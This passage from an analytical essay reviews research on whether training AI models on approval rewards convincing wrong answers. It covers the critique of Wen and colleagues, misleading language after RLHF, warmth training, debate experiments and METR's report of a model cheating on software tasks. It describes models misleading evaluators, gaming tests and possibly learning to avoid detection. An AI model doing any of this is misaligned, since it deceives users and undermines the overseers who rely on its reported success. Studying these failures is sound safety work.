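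The question model lacked information too. The code cut off the passage so early that GPT-4o classified the remaining text as insufficient to determine the correct answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each resulting model gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. In the approval formula, the setup kept Δ*p* close to zero, so a model could raise its reward only by writing better arguments for guesses.

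They then corrected the setup for the general reward by giving the whole passage to both the reward model and the question model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52 to about 50 percent.

In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but one of their own runs suggests a more complicated explanation. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full passage to learn to be right. But the pattern they were looking for, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not appear even with the cut passages, so the newer model or the different prompts must have contributed to its disappearance. Their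 definition of reward hacking also excludes cases where the reward rises while accuracy stays the same, even though Wen and colleagues reported that pattern for approval and it is the one that matters for step 6.

The critics also did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's wrong answers became more convincing. Suppose the approval rate for wrong answers (*b*) rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while the rate for right answers (*a*) stayed at 0.8. With accuracy rising from 49 to 72 percent, approved right answers would still grow from 39 to 58 percent of outputs, and approved wrong answers would shrink from 20 to 17 percent. Both the critics and the original researchers could then be right about what they measured, and approval would have become a more reliable guide to correctness.

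According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that these flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators often have too little information. The first author also pointed out that human judges in an earlier study couldn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. They add that the original paper presents its training setup as standard without mentioning the restrictions.

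The critics have the better case that the setup is not standard, since a developer would normally give a model the document it has to answer questions about. But the experiment is still informative as a simulation of tasks that are too hard for both the model and its evaluator, which do exist. It shows what behavior approval-based training rewards when neither can find the right answer, but not how often that happens.

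The programming result is less affected, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and passing two tests gives at least some information about correctness. But about 35 percent of the descriptions exceeded the length limit, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged the dense, unreadable code that misled evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this setup with corrections, so the increase in false approvals from 29.6 to 47.9 percent is still the best available evidence for step 5 on a task with right answers, though it comes from one small model, ten evaluators and a deliberately weak reward.

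Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and write that this has already happened in products that optimized for users' feedback. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew seems to be an example. Their doubts are about feedback from paid annotators, who may have clearer instructions and more time than users.

### Satisfied raters and worse answers

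Other studies have measured how a model's language or accuracy changes when training makes it more pleasing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of its responses rated 5, the highest score, rose by 48 percent to more than 80 percent. Four kinds of misleading language also became much more common on the Marketplace benchmark: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering.

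This experiment doesn't provide an estimate of *b*, because misleading language isn't the same as a wrong output. But it does add to the evidence on paltering. Costello and colleagues saw paltering in a model they had told to promote conspiracy theories truthfully, whereas training on ratings increased it here.

It is easier to seem right without being right when evaluators judge by appearances. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and a wrong answer can easily be long, formal and full of citations. The study calls for larger and more varied samples that include experts, so it is weak evidence about professional evaluators. Still, the finding resembles the link between information and persuasion in the political experiments.

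A pleasing style can also make a model wrong more often. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports tests of several models before and after training for a warmer tone. On questions with known answers, the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent.

| Questions about | Increase in error rate after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
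| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

On average, warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points. The researchers rewarded warmth, not approval, so the result bears on step 6 only if evaluators like warmth. If they do, training on approval could lower *p* without making any particular wrong answer more convincing. With *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.4, losing 7.43 points of accuracy would lower approval by about 3 points. If a warm tone raised approval of all answers by more than that, the developer would see approval rise while accuracy fell.

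Finding out whether models are becoming more sycophantic over time requires giving the same test to successive models. The rerun of published quirks on newer models did this and found growing approval of users' preferences, the kind of trend step 6 predicts. But if models were faking more in general, they should also have invented more academic references, and they almost stopped doing that.

### One adviser or two debaters

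In Wen and colleagues' experiment, an evaluator saw one argument from one model. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared this kind of setup with one in which a second model argues for the opposite answer. They also used questions from QuALITY with two possible answers, but only the models could read the story, so the judges, who were people or other models, had to decide from the arguments.

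With a single adviser, called a consultant, a model argued for an answer that was correct half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. In a debate, two copies of the same model defended opposite answers for three rounds. In both cases, a tool marked which quotations really came from the story, and the arguments totaled at most 900 words. To make the models more persuasive, the researchers had another model pick the most convincing of up to 16 drafts, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the *Science* study.

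| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The results with one adviser give *a* − *b* in the approval formula, which is the difference in approval between right and wrong answers. Since the adviser is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is the average of *a* and 1 − *b*, so *a* − *b* equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The difference is 56 points for people and 8 for model judges. A developer who replaced human evaluators with models like these would lose most of it.

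As advisers arguing without an opponent became more persuasive, those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones, and the model judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier post-training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debates, the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew as the debaters became more persuasive, and accuracy rose. A debater can point out the weakness of an opponent's false argument, and a more skillful debater does this better.

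Ordinary training on approval is much closer to the single adviser than to a debate, because an evaluator usually sees one model's answer, or two answers from a model that isn't trying to refute itself. The adviser result is therefore good support for step 5, because it shows that choosing outputs for their persuasiveness can raise *b* more than *a*, at least when the judge is a model (here GPT-4-Turbo) that can't read the source. The trend may be weaker in people, who were still 78 percent accurate with a persuasive adviser.

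The debate result shows that persuasiveness isn't harmful in itself, and that a developer may be able to change its effect by changing what evaluators see. But the improvement relied on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story that made its answer correct. In their experiment, the debaters differed from the judge only in having read the text. The researchers leave open whether debate works when the models reason better than the judge or draw on knowledge that no tool can verify.

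Another result in their study is surprising given the six-step argument. The best predictor of a debater's persuasiveness was the underlying model, not the number of drafts it could choose from. In the political experiments, by contrast, selection made the small Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. General ability may be harder to replace when an argument has to fit the evidence. If so, step 1 is less true of evaluation than of politics. However, the tournament included only four models, and none had further training for debate.

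The strongest model judge was also more accurate than the weaker ones across the whole range of debaters. In debates without judge interaction, when Khan and colleagues counted only human verdicts given with at least 75 percent confidence, they kept 65 percent of the questions and accuracy rose to 94 percent. A developer could likewise train only on confident verdicts, although evaluators in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task became fully confident in wrong answers more often.

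### Do errors become harder to find?

"Increasingly" in step 6 is accurate only if *b*, or at least the benefit of raising it, grows as models improve. Wen and colleagues used models of only one size, so their experiment can't show whether this happens. To test it, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on approval and have the same evaluators judge them under the same time limits.

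The most recent evidence is from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which tested how well models could recognize wrong outputs that had passed an incomplete set of automatic checks. All three models tested as readers did well on the errors of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. But two leading models scored only 0.592 to 0.639 on errors from leading models, slightly better than chance. GPT-5.6 did somewhat better in one blind session, though still far worse than any reader did on the small model's errors. It may also have been familiar with some of the material.

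The paper presents this comparison as motivation for further work, not as a result. The two leading models were also given the kind of errors they make themselves, which a model may fail to detect for reasons other than subtlety.

Even a solid finding of this kind wouldn't show that training on approval caused the change. A model that improves will probably stop making obvious mistakes before subtle ones, so its remaining errors will be harder to find even if it is rewarded only for correctness. It will also make fewer errors if the tasks stay the same. If it makes half as many as before, *b* has to double to keep faked approval at the same level. That is impossible if evaluators already approve more than half of wrong outputs, as they did on the questions in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

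An evaluator could still concentrate on hard tasks if models reliably got the easy ones right, but two studies suggest they don't. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that, across several families of models, tasks that are easy for people are also easier for models, but that making models larger and training them to follow instructions had not made them reliable on easy tasks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) later found that almost every leading model made mistakes on almost every benchmark of simple tasks, even after the researchers removed faulty questions and corrected wrong answer keys.

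That cleanup also showed how hard it is to measure evaluator error. On one benchmark, it reduced the average number of mistakes per model from 56.2 to 9.9, so more than four fifths of the apparent mistakes came from the benchmark. On another, the number fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. A faulty answer key rejects some correct answers, which lowers *a*. Researchers who use one to estimate *b* will also count some correct answers as successful fakes. The problem gets worse as models improve, because they make fewer real mistakes while the number of faults in the key stays the same.

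Evaluators can also improve, especially with help from AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early test in which people with limited time answered QuALITY questions with a chatbot's help. They were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the model alone, but did worse than the best human teams without a time limit. The chatbot's help made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy on these questions, but a worse one on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects.

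The chatbot in that experiment had no assigned answer to defend, unlike Khan and colleagues' advisers. This contrast suggests that AI can help or mislead an evaluator depending on what the developer asks it to do. So *b* may rise or fall as models improve, depending on whether developers use them mostly to produce outputs or also to check them. But an assistant trained on evaluators' approval could learn to produce convincing criticism as well as convincing answers, and the 2022 experiment didn't test that.

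### Success that nobody had to approve

A model can also get credit for work it hasn't done without persuading anyone. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

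| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol did 24 times as much work by cheating as it could really do. METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and few of its tasks are very long, so reclassifying attempts on those tasks can change the estimate enormously. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

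The gap still matters for step 4. Most of these tasks are scored automatically, so seeming right meant satisfying a program, and confident prose or a long list of claims wouldn't have helped. The falling price of correct answers on checkable tasks is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because some of the success on them may not be real. Cheating isn't the only reason, since METR also reports that AI agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

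To correct for cheating, METR's usual method has software and people flag suspicious attempts, which several reviewers then examine. Any cheating they missed would still count as success, even in the 11.3-hour estimate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behavior was obvious enough to detect. METR writes that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of this behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Any measurement of faked approval over time has the same problem, because evaluators catching fewer fakes could mean that the model is wrong less often or that *b* has gone up.
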